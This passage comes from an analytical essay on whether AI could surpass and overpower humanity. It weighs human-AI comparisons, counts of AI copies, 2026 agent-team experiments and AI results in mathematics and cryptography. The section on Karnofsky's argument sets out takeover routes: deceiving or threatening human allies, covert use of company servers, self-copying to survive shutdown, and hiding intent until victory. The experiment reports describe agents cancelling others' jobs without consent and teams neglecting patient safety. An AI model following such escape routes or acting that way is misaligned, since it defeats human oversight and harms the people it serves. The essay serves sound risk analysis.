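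Their later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that advances in AI could improve the performance of both AI alone and people using AI. It also calls superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". Only the charge of impossibility is a claim about the world that needs evidence, since incoherence is a fault in a definition. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept one exception, chess, so the disagreement that evidence can settle is over how many important tasks resemble it.

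### Google DeepMind's fixed opponent

Superintelligence is also hard to define if the people it is compared with can use AI. Genewein and colleagues point out that people allowed to use any tool could in theory match a superintelligence at every task by building one and asking it to do the task. No system could count as superhuman by that standard.

They therefore compare AI with people who have only the tools that existed before modern AI. A superintelligence, in their sense, must at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology available in 2010. It must also be perhaps ten or more times faster. The group is about the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation, and ten years would be too short for the experts to build a superintelligence first. A group of 30,000 would put in 300,000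 person-years of work, roughly the total for the Manhattan Project, and the AI would have to do better in one year.

The human side is judged by the best result the group could hypothetically achieve, whether through its most brilliant member or joint effort. The comparison therefore also covers problems where extra people do not help, such as the hardest ones in mathematics.

Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is superintelligent when it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans. They think this bar could be quite a bit higher than their own, because people might be able to use AI to amplify their abilities for a long time. They rejected the definition partly because its name could mislead readers. Even if people could no longer contribute any thinking, AI would still need them to produce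 things that humans find useful and worthwhile.

The 2010 standard has the advantage of being fixed, but no AI system will ever fight the people of 2010. A system could easily meet the standard and be only slightly ahead of the people of its own time, who would have AI systems too. The obsolescence standard compares AI with the right people, and it allows Narayanan and Kapoor's claim to be tested by checking whether AI does better when people join in. But this is a test of cooperation, and a system that gained nothing from human help could still lose a conflict with humans who had a second system of the same quality.

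### What people still add

Barak and Edelman note in their essay that during the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess engine consistently beat engines playing alone. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, and the jump in engine strength that followed. They presume that the human would now be unnecessary.

Other work shows that adding people to an AI can worsen its results. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. At spotting fake hotel reviews, for example, people were right 55% of the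 time, AI 73%, and people with AI 69%. The combinations did worse at making decisions than at creating content.

Those experiments tested AI systems that are now several years old, but the problem they reveal may persist with newer ones. People using an AI are certain to match its performance only if they know when to defer to it. If they overrule it at the wrong moments, the same AI acting alone can outperform them.

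More recent evidence comes from AI research, where people now direct agents through much longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents are affecting the company's own research. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI estimated how often agents completed tasks without human intervention, grouping the tasks by how long they would take a person.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
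|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

From August to mid-October, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Between March and October, researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so better delegation could account for some of the improvement.

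These figures measure how often agents could do without people, but not how much people added when they stepped in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes OpenAI's interviews with its researchers, which partly address this. The interviewees criticised the agents' research judgment. They said that the ideas they discussed behind the GPT-6 Astra model came from humans, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months.

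An earlier OpenAI report described a similar division of labour. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over six months needed at least one human intervention, and agents did little high-level planning. In its own summary, quoted in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI says humans are "still central to AI development". The interviews suggest that they are central mainly as a source of direction and judgment, the role that Barak and Edelman gave to the human chief executive.

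AI help also seems to be increasing what the combined team can achieve. The Rundown AI reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied the pace of development at Anthropic and found that scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. This was not a controlled experiment, and the result may not carry over to research with less clear goals, but it is some evidence that the target is moving as Grace said it would.

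### Testing people and AI in the same job

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether AI can also take over the direction of research. Jaffe and Sherburn wanted to measure "experimental taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them, separately from coding skill. A "Researcher", either a human expert or an AI model, therefore described each experiment in words. A "Coder", always the same AI model, carried it out and reported the results, and the Researcher then designed the next experiment.

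There were eight tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end AI chip and last up to 120 hours in all. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They paid the experts to review the relevant research first, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. They then calculated

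compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed ÷ computing time the AI needed

for reaching the same score. A model that needed 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 would have a multiplier of 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months since. The quality of the final results, regardless of the computing time used, improved more slowly and showed no such acceleration.

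The experiment resembles a small version of Barak and Edelman's contest, because a human and an AI take turns directing the same AI engineer. The AI won, which counts against any confident claim that AI's advantage stops at engineering. But the contest lasted five days at most, and the Researcher got a quick, reliable score for each attempt. By Barak and Edelman's standard, this is still a short-term goal. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. They did not test the ability to choose which problems to work on.

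The results also bear on Grace's argument that smooth access to an ability matters little for large tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn let one model, Opus 4.8, do both jobs itself instead of directing a separate Coder. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when the jobs were separate, which is well within the margin of error. Combining the jobs cut the cost of the AI models roughly in half. If people lose as little as the model did by working through a separate system, Grace is right that smoother access to its own abilities gives an agent little advantage in tasks of this size, apart from the savings.

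People had some strengths that the models lacked. Those who made the best human attempts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another strong model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. The experts and the models showed similar originality. Most of the experts' final entries combined existing methods, and neither side produced anything that counted as a new invention under Jaffe and Sherburn's classification.

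A person who is good at recognising chance results and an AI that is good at choosing experiments might do better together than either does alone. The experiment did not test this, because the rules barred the experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The human chief executive had an AI engineer but no AI adviser. A third group, made up of experts advised by Opus 5.5, would have allowed the comparison that Grace, Barak and Edelman, and Narayanan and Kapoor all consider the relevant one.

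## How many AI workers there could be and how well they would cooperate

AI systems only slightly more capable than a person with good tools could still be dangerous in large numbers. Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its computers allow. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, builds on this point in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He argues that AI of merely human ability could defeat all of humanity, by which he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone.

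### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky leaves aside why AI would attack. He assumes that people, "for some weird reason", keep building AI systems that have human-like research and planning abilities and that coordinate to overthrow humanity.

1. The first such system can do any intellectual task that a person could do while working remotely from a computer. It has no body and is not much cleverer than a human.
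2. Training the system takes far more computing power than running it. The computing power that went into training could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year.
3. The copies do valuable work. The money pays for more hardware, and their research on efficiency lets the same hardware run more copies, so the population could soon reach billions.
4. Each copy might have the skills of a highly paid scientist, engineer or trader. Together they could have a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one.
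5. A population of that size could find a way to protect itself from shutdown, and then gather enough resources to overpower humanity.

The fifth step is the hardest, because humans could switch off the servers. Karnofsky thinks the AI systems would need at least one "headquarters", a property where they could safely run computers and factories, and he suggests several ways to get one:

- They could win over human allies with profitable ideas, promises, deception or threats. The allies could then rent servers and buy property in their own names.
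- They could exploit security holes in a company's servers, and seem to be working for the company while using its machines for their own plans.
- If they already operated drones and other military equipment, they could defend some territory themselves or make a deal with a government.

From there they could earn money, develop weapons and help manufacture robots with hidden back doors. Karnofsky expects them to behave well most of the time until they see a real chance of winning, much as a population does before a revolution, so a few early incidents might not persuade people to stop using AI. He also does not think running only a few AI systems would be safe, because a single one that escaped could copy itself onto other computers, recruit a few allies and use its earnings to rent more machines.

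Much of this depends on skill rather than numbers. Having more copies of an AI does not make any one blackmail attempt more frightening, for example. More copies help most with the parts of the plan that resemble ordinary work, such as earning money, doing research and searching software for security holes.

### Counting the copies

Karnofsky's estimate comes from one division:

copies running for a year = training compute ÷ compute per worker-year

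He took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing power it would take to match human abilities. He assumed that training takes 10^30 operations and that each copy then needs 10^14 operations per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the answer is

10^30 ÷ (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 3.2 × 10^8

or about 300 million copies. As Karnofsky says, that is between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population, which he puts at 5 billion. It may even be an understatement, because the copies would run day and night. If a person works 2,000 hours a year, 300 million copies would put in as many hours as 1.3 billion people.

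The inputs to Karnofsky's calculation are open to question. His training figure is about ten times what Cotra's report expected to be available in 2036, the date he uses, and his running figure is a tenth of the report's central estimate. Using the report's figures for both would reduce his answer to about 3 million copies. Karnofsky notes that the report's central assumptions as a whole would give more copies than his do, but at a later date.

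Current models need far less training than he assumed. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. Suppose, purely as an assumption, that each copy needs 2 × 10^12 operations per second. That would fit a model that performs 200 billion operations for each word or piece of a word and produces ten of them a second. The number of copies is then at most

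10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^12 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 1.6 × 10^6

or about 1.6 million. Other companies' models may have needed more training. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which would give nearly 16 million copies at the same running cost, though a larger model would probably cost more to run.

The formula gives fewer copies of a model if a company finds a cheaper way to train it, although the world's computers can run just as many as before. Cheaper training might even increase the danger, because more people could then train such a model. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN worries that Anthropic's low figures undermine proposals to control AI by monitoring large computer clusters.

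The formula also leaves out every computer not used in the training. The research group Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the world's AI chips were equivalent to about 16 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia model, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of them. A better estimate would start from all the chips that AI systems could use. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, did this for Epoch AI, using projected shipments of the memory that AI chips need. They found that the chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models, or billions based on cheaper ones, though slow data centre construction could delay this.

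Their result also suggests that 2 × 10^12 operations per second is too low for the best models. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, so 16 million of them could in theory run 8 billion copies at that rate, far more copies than Li and Bye expect of the most capable models. In practice the chips could run fewer, because they spend much of their time moving data in and out of memory, and because an agent has to read as well as write.

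Karnofsky's estimate of the computing power each AI copy needs is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that a huge population of AI systems could hide in a relatively small space, perhaps underground. If each copy needs 10^14 operations per second, one H100 could run at most ten, so 300 million copies would need at least 30 million chips, nearly twice the world's stock at the end of 2025. A secret site with 10,000 chips could run at most 100,000 copies, about as many workers as the Manhattan Project had. That is still alarming, but it does not rival the human population.

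The number of copies could grow quickly, however. Genewein and colleagues multiply three trends. Each year, chips provide about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on them, and better algorithms get about three times as much out of the same hardware:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold growth a year. After a decade at that rate, there could be 10 billion copies for every one that can run today, which is more than the number of people alive. Even if spending stopped growing, they expect the cost of a fixed amount of AI work to fall by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a budget that runs 1.6 million copies today would run 300 million in just under four years.

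But these would be copies of today's models, which still fail as agents at many tasks that take a person a few hours. Better models might cost more to run. Genewein and colleagues add that in a contest, such as attacking and defending computer networks, both sides may need the best models available, so huge numbers of cheap copies might be less useful than the projection suggests.

### Whose ends the work would serve

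The number of copies matters less to Grace than how much of their work would serve their own ends. She expects much AI labour to have no goal of its own, and most of the rest to go into the tasks people intended. Her point can be put as a product:

labour spent on gaining power = total AI labour × share that is goal-directed × share of that serving the AI's own goals × share of that spent on gaining power

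Suppose that half of AI labour is goal-directed, that a tenth of this serves the AI systems' own goals, and that half of that tenth is spent on gaining power. Power-seeking would then take up 2.5% of all AI labour. With 1.6 million copies, that equals the work of 40,000, less than half the workforce of the Manhattan Project, and with 300 million copies it equals the work of 7.5 million. Grace's objection is therefore strong if the number of copies is in the low millions, but with hundreds of millions it holds only if the shares are much smaller than these.

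Karnofsky avoids the objection by assuming that all the AI systems work together against humanity. He could also reply that the share of AI labour spent on rebellion might rise suddenly. In a revolution, people who spent almost none of their time rebelling one month may spend all of it rebelling the next. But AI systems would have to find allies, servers and weapons before the revolt, using only the labour they could divert unnoticed.

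Likewise, very few of the 5 billion people of working age spend any time defending against AI, so comparing all of them with the total number of AI copies makes humanity look better prepared than it is. A fairer comparison would be between the labour that AI systems secretly put into gaining power and the labour that people and their own AI systems put into preventing it.

Grace is somewhat reassured that people may have time to adapt. In her scenario, AI does a minuscule fraction of all cognitive labour at first and most of it only after several decades. By then, people have long experience with AI systems trying to grab power. The estimates from 2026 make such a slow transition less likely. Li and Bye calculate that agents running on two years' worth of chip production could easily work more hours than all American knowledge workers do today. An hour of an agent's work may be worth much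 less than an hour of a person's, but the number of hours could grow within years rather than decades.

### The advantages of digital minds

A workforce of copies would also differ from a human workforce of the same size. Besides greater speed and memory, Genewein and colleagues list three advantages of digital minds that increase with more computing power:

- They can move from one computer to another, perhaps even while running.
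- They can make exact copies of themselves, including everything they have learned.
- They can share experience directly. One copy can learn from a recording of what another did, and identical systems can even pool the adjustments that training makes to them.

A human organisation may need years to train each specialist, whereas an AI organisation could train one on many lifetimes of simulated experience, run as many copies as it needed, and pause them when the work was done. AI systems' ability to move and copy themselves matters most for Karnofsky's scenario. If a system had a backup elsewhere, it would survive the shutdown of a data centre, although its work would be interrupted.

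These advantages have limits. Genewein and colleagues note that watching someone else make decisions is not always enough to learn how to make them, and that brains may be more energy-efficient. They also cite Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, general ideas about the world because they can communicate so little at a time. A machine that can exchange data freely might never need such ideas and so never develop them, although training on human data seems to supply at least some of them.

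Exact copying can even be a handicap, because copies with the same information may all make the same choice when a job requires them to split up. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a test of this with groups of nine agents. In one condition, each agent in a group received a different random number. One model chose option A 158 times out of 216 with these numbers, about as often as the 160 times without them. But its choices now varied within each group, which let nine of the 24 groups finish all eight of their jobs.

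Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear whether to expect AI societies made up of huge numbers of near-identical copies that cooperate extremely closely, or a market of very different specialists.

### How teams of AI agents perform

Two experimental papers from 2026 compare teams of agents with a single agent doing the same job. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked whether a team has the same priorities as one agent based on the same model. In their main task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and to cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, at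 an average cost of

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

Each team had a manager and eight coders. The manager divided the program into eight parts, and the coders could not message one another. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which to give up.

Teams of Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, produced programs that caught sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's programs did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weakest models. On a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. So a model's general ability did not predict how safely a team of its copies would behave.

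Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice harm to patients, or try to fix the harm they noticed. Across the five models, the single agent outscored the team by an average of 24 points. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points, although they explained less of the gap in the news task. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and put one coder in charge of the safety of the whole program.

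The teams did worse on safety but better on cost, because treating fewer patients misses more cases but saves money, so these results don't show that the teams were bad at pursuing goals. The experiment builds on work by Shen and colleagues, which found that simulated firms staffed by AI agents were more effective than single agents but less aligned. Companies may therefore have good reasons to use teams that neglect things a single agent would have taken care of. This risk is real, but it is very different from agents cooperating to seize power.

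In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that worked for different people. They built 77 scenarios in which users shared a limited resource: an overnight computing budget, a queue for adding code to a project before a deadline, a clinic's full calendar, or a group order or booking. They tested one agent serving everyone, separate agents that could message each other, and separate agents that could not. The table gives the results for two Claude models when separate agents could communicate.

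| Shared resource | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Code queue | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

The first two rows give the value achieved as a share of the best possible. The clinic row gives the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs. In the group orders, a single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as separate agents did.

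Messages helped in some settings but not others. Without them, Opus 5 agents achieved only 7% of the best possible value from the computing budget. At the clinic, where they could also read shared notes, they did better without messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%).

A more basic problem in larger teams was that many agents did nothing. In the computing-budget scenarios, 82% of agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol took some action in teams of four, or about three agents per team, but only 25% did in teams of sixteen, or about four per team. For Sonnet 5 the share fell from 66% to 10%, so the larger teams had fewer active agents than the smaller ones. The large and small teams faced different scenarios, which may explain part of the drop. Still, if extra agents often stay idle, Karnofsky's headcount could greatly overstate how much work a population of copies would do.

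Agents also interfered with each other. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run on average, though Opus 5 agents never did. In more than half of the runs where Claude agents handled group orders or bookings, at least one agent made an unsupported claim about a person.

Many of these failures had simple remedies. Adding a leader with instructions to put the most valuable jobs first helped teams of four and eight Claude agents outperform the single agent, though teams of sixteen still did not. At the clinic, three extra instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' score from 70.5% to 95.3%, which also beat the single agent. Poor cooperation is therefore unlikely to protect humanity for long, because an AI system could also appoint a leader and write clear instructions. This might be harder to do in secret. The researchers could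 watch many failed runs and adjust the instructions, but each failure could expose a group that was hiding from humans.

Both experiments differ greatly from Karnofsky's scenario. The largest teams had about fifty agents, and nobody asked the agents to work against humans or hide anything from them. Paliskara and colleagues also gave their agents users with different wishes, whereas copies plotting together would share an aim. Their results are better evidence on whether AI systems with different owners would work together smoothly, a condition for the worldwide coordination Karnofsky assumes.

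Paliskara and colleagues mention that OpenAI used a large number of agents working together to obtain its result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They also mention two cases in which groups of agents did serious harm, the Hugging Face incident and the hijacking of a public wiki, and say that this misalignment arose even though the agents shared the goal of solving a security task. These cases are better evidence than either experiment that many agents can combine their efforts, including in ways their developers did not want. But people had set the agents' tasks, so the cases do not show that AI systems would unite around an aim of their own.

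## How much room there is above human ability

An AI system can outdo people by a wide margin only at tasks with headroom, where the best possible performance is far above the human best. Tic-tac-toe has none, because a competent adult can force a draw against any opponent. Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom in the domains that would decide a conflict between AI and humanity, but she does not think this is obvious.

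### Which tasks have headroom

Grace describes three kinds of task that seem to have little.

1. People know what the best performance looks like and can get close to it. Besides tic-tac-toe, her examples are solving a Rubik's cube reliably and extracting energy from fuel.
2. People already get most of the value. A fork is useful mainly because it has prongs on a handle. A machine might improve forks more than twice as fast as human designers do, but if today's forks are 95% as good as a fork can be, a perfect one would be only about 5% better.
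3. Improvement quickly becomes intractable. Some problems need more computation than anyone could ever do, and chaotic systems such as the weather are hard for anyone to predict far ahead.

A task can also leave little room to improve on human performance because it is too difficult even for a more intelligent mind. This is easy to overlook, because it is natural to assume that such a mind would do much better than humans on very difficult tasks.

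Grace expects a lot of headroom in four other kinds of task:

- contests, where the value of a performance depends on whether it beats the opponent's
- tasks where doing the job twice as fast is twice as good, and thinking time sets the pace
- tasks where there is some reason to believe that the best possible performance is far beyond anything people have seen
- tasks that people do inefficiently

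Grace uses arithmetic as an example of human inefficiency. Even before calculators, someone could have predicted that machines would be much faster at it, because people can hold only a few digits in their heads and nothing about arithmetic requires that limit. People also reuse mental abilities that suit other purposes. Grace suspects, for example, that she uses her intuitions about water to think about macroeconomics.

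AI can outperform humans in a contest without increasing what there is to win. Suppose two companies compete for a contract worth $10 million. A slightly better bid wins the whole contract, so each company has a reason to keep improving its bid for as long as its rival does. But if both spend $1 million on AI to write their bids, one company still wins the same $10 million contract, and together they are $2 million poorer than if neither had.

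To take over a government, an AI system would have to win the contest for power, but it would not have to govern better than its predecessors. An advantage in a contest disappears if the other side acquires systems of similar quality, however, and this can protect humanity. Grace imagines incredible virtual prosecutors facing incredible virtual defence attorneys, with everything as it was before.

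Jenner and Treutlein rightly replied that the argument for catastrophe does not need most tasks to have headroom, so listing tasks without headroom does little to weaken it. They also thought there was clearly a lot of headroom in taking over the world, meaning that AI will be better at taking over than people are at defending. They gave no further argument because they expected most of their readers to agree, but Grace considers that question open.

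### Measuring headroom in chess

Grace suggests that someone might estimate how high chess ratings would have to go before play became perfect. Chess is a good place to try, because machines have already gone well past the best humans and the Elo rating system puts a number on the difference. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the higher-rated player's expected score per game is

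expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, a lead of 400 gives 91%, and a lead of 800 gives 99%.

The highest official chess rating any human has reached is 2882, by Magnus Carlsen in 2014. The best chess engines are rated around 3600 or higher on separate engine lists. A gap of about 720 points gives the engine an expected score of 98%, so Carlsen at his peak could have expected about three draws in a hundred games. The comparison is rough, because engines earn their ratings mainly by playing one another.

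Perfect play might be better still. The formula can be turned round to give the gap between two players from the weaker one's expected score, s:

D = 400 × log10((1 − s)/s)

Suppose the best engine drew half its games against a perfect player and lost the rest. Its score would be 25%, which would put perfect play about 190 Elo points above it. If it drew only one game in ten, the gap would be about 510 points. Nobody knows the true figure, because nobody has solved chess. But the leading engines draw so many games against each other from the normal starting position that tournament organisers often start them from positions that favour one side. This suggests that perfect play is not far above the engines, although two engines with the same blind spots would also draw a lot.

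So chess has at least 700 points of headroom above the best human, and engines may already have used up most of it. They did not do so through speed alone. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking just five moves ahead for each side by brute force would mean examining

35^10 ≈ 3 × 10^15

sequences. Genewein and colleagues point out that simply giving brute-force search more computing power fails in almost every serious domain, chess included. Engines improved because they got better at judging positions and at deciding which moves to ignore.

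A rating gap measures how reliably one player beats another under the rules of the game when both start with the same pieces. It doesn't measure how much the victory is worth, and opponents in real conflicts rarely start with equal resources.

### Limits that apply to any mind

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would apply even to a superintelligence. They do not say how close people already are to each one, so the last column of this table gives a rough judgment, based on the considerations below.

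| Limit | What it means | Where it starts to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Signals cannot travel faster than light, and computing takes energy | Far above human level |
| Logic | Some questions have no general method of solution | Equally for people and machines |
| Complexity | The cost of solving some problems exactly grows explosively with their size | Near human level in the worst cases, often far above it in ordinary ones |
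| Real time | Experiments that nobody can simulate precisely run at their own pace | Near human level |
| Physical manipulation | Building things takes time, energy and materials | Near human level |
| Ignorance | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurement limit prediction and control | Near human level in many social and biological matters |

The physical limits are remote. One of them, Landauer's principle, sets the minimum energy needed to erase a single bit of information, which is about 3 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, which would pay for

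20 ÷ (3 × 10^−21) ≈ 7 × 10^21

erasures per second. By the central estimate in Cotra's report, matching a brain takes about 10^15 operations per second. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, physics would allow about 7,000 times as much computation on the same power. The speed of light is similarly generous, at about three million times the speed of the fastest nerve signals.

Limits from complexity theory can apply much sooner. If each added item doubles the time a problem takes to solve, a computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more items in the same time, because 2^20 is about a million. But as Genewein and colleagues note, such limits often describe the worst case, and good approximate solutions may need far less work. For example, a delivery company can use a short route without finding the shortest possible one.

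The time physical processes take, the need to handle physical objects, and gaps in knowledge already slow down human projects, and they would slow down an AI system from the start. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a biologist still has to wait for cells to grow, though greater intelligence can help it choose better experiments.

There is also a theoretical ceiling on intelligence in general. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of Genewein's co-authors, proposed a score that averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could simulate:

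score = Σ 2^(−K) × V

The sum runs over all such tasks, V is the agent's expected reward from a task, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simpler tasks count more. Hutter also defined an ideal agent, AIXI, that achieves the highest possible score. It considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, updates their probabilities as it observes more, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but increasingly powerful systems could approximate it.

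Nothing on this scale marks the human level as a natural stopping point. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off there, at least if the comparison includes large groups of AI systems. They expect diminishing returns or hard limits on computing power to determine where it stops. But a system could rise a long way up the scale and still be no better than a good diplomat at negotiating a ceasefire.

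### Brains and ribosomes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares argue that human brains are nowhere near the limits of what is physically possible. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the case from speed. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. Suppose that it took 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of a single firing. A machine would still think

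1,000,000,000 ÷ (100 × 1,000) = 10,000

times faster than a person. It would get through a year's thinking in about 53 minutes.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as an illustration of what physics permits, not as a forecast, and they regard 1,000 operations as a generous allowance. The claim about physics is hard to fault, but it is weaker evidence about the machines people will actually build, since today's language models write perhaps tens of times faster than a person types. Distance would also matter more to a faster mind. Light takes at least 0.07 seconds to reach the far side of the Earth, which would feel like 11 minutes to a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human's.

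Soares gave a different kind of example in his short reply to Grace, where he wrote that ribosomes show there are superpowers that depend on cognition. A ribosome is the part of a living cell that builds proteins by following genetic instructions. Cells use ribosomes to make everything from muscle to venom out of common materials, and they can copy the whole apparatus in under an hour. Humans have designed nothing as versatile. Soares did not spell out his argument, but presumably it is that humans have the raw materials and the energy, so they must lack the understanding, and a mind that had it could build things that no present-day factory can.

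The example proves that such machinery is possible, and it makes it plausible that biotechnology has a lot of room above human ability. It is less clear whether better thinking is all that humans would need to build it. Evolution produced the ribosome without thinking, through an enormous number of trials over a very long time. A superintelligence might replace nearly all of those trials with reasoning and simulation. If it couldn't, its progress would depend on laboratory experiments.

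### What AI did in mathematics in 2026

In 2022, Grace had to argue mostly from first principles about how much room there is above human ability, but mathematics now offers direct evidence. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) uses a ranking of open problems by how often papers mention them. It reports that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

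The ranking matters because very able people have given a great deal of attention to problems that hundreds of papers mention, while an obscure problem may have stayed open only because nobody competent had spent a month on it. Counterexamples, which patient search might be enough to find, made up only a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

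Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and in October published results on 372 of them. The model solved 63% of these in full and special cases of another 27%. Each took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs within days and repaired fourteen others, which the researchers consider normal for frontier mathematics.

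Some of the results surprised specialists because of what was proved, and others because of the method used. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens writes that he had thought one theorem, "Quasi-Riemann", was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recalls the saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they keep reusing. One of his own, which replaces a geometric shape with an object from a different branch of mathematics, appeared in the solutions to two problems that he thought could not be further apart. This fits Grace's category of tasks that people do inefficiently. The trick was already in the literature, but no human had tried it on both problems, perhaps because no human knows enough mathematics to see everywhere a trick might work.

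The results are much weaker evidence about power. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation central to signal processing. The standard method takes a number of steps proportional to n log n for n data points. The new one breaks a theoretical barrier by reducing this to n (log n)^0.9999999999999, but for a billion data points the saving is less than one part in a trillion, even if the new method has no extra overhead. Aaronson does expect some of the ideas to have practical value once people understand them, or once AI takes over the work of applying them too.

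### Breaking codes

Cryptography is closer to conflict, because one side designs a code and the other tries to break it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures meant to resist forgery even by quantum computers. Experts designed HAWK, and Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes them as an international team that included the cryptographer Leo Ducas. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Claude Mythos Preview, working with an Anthropic researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography, found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

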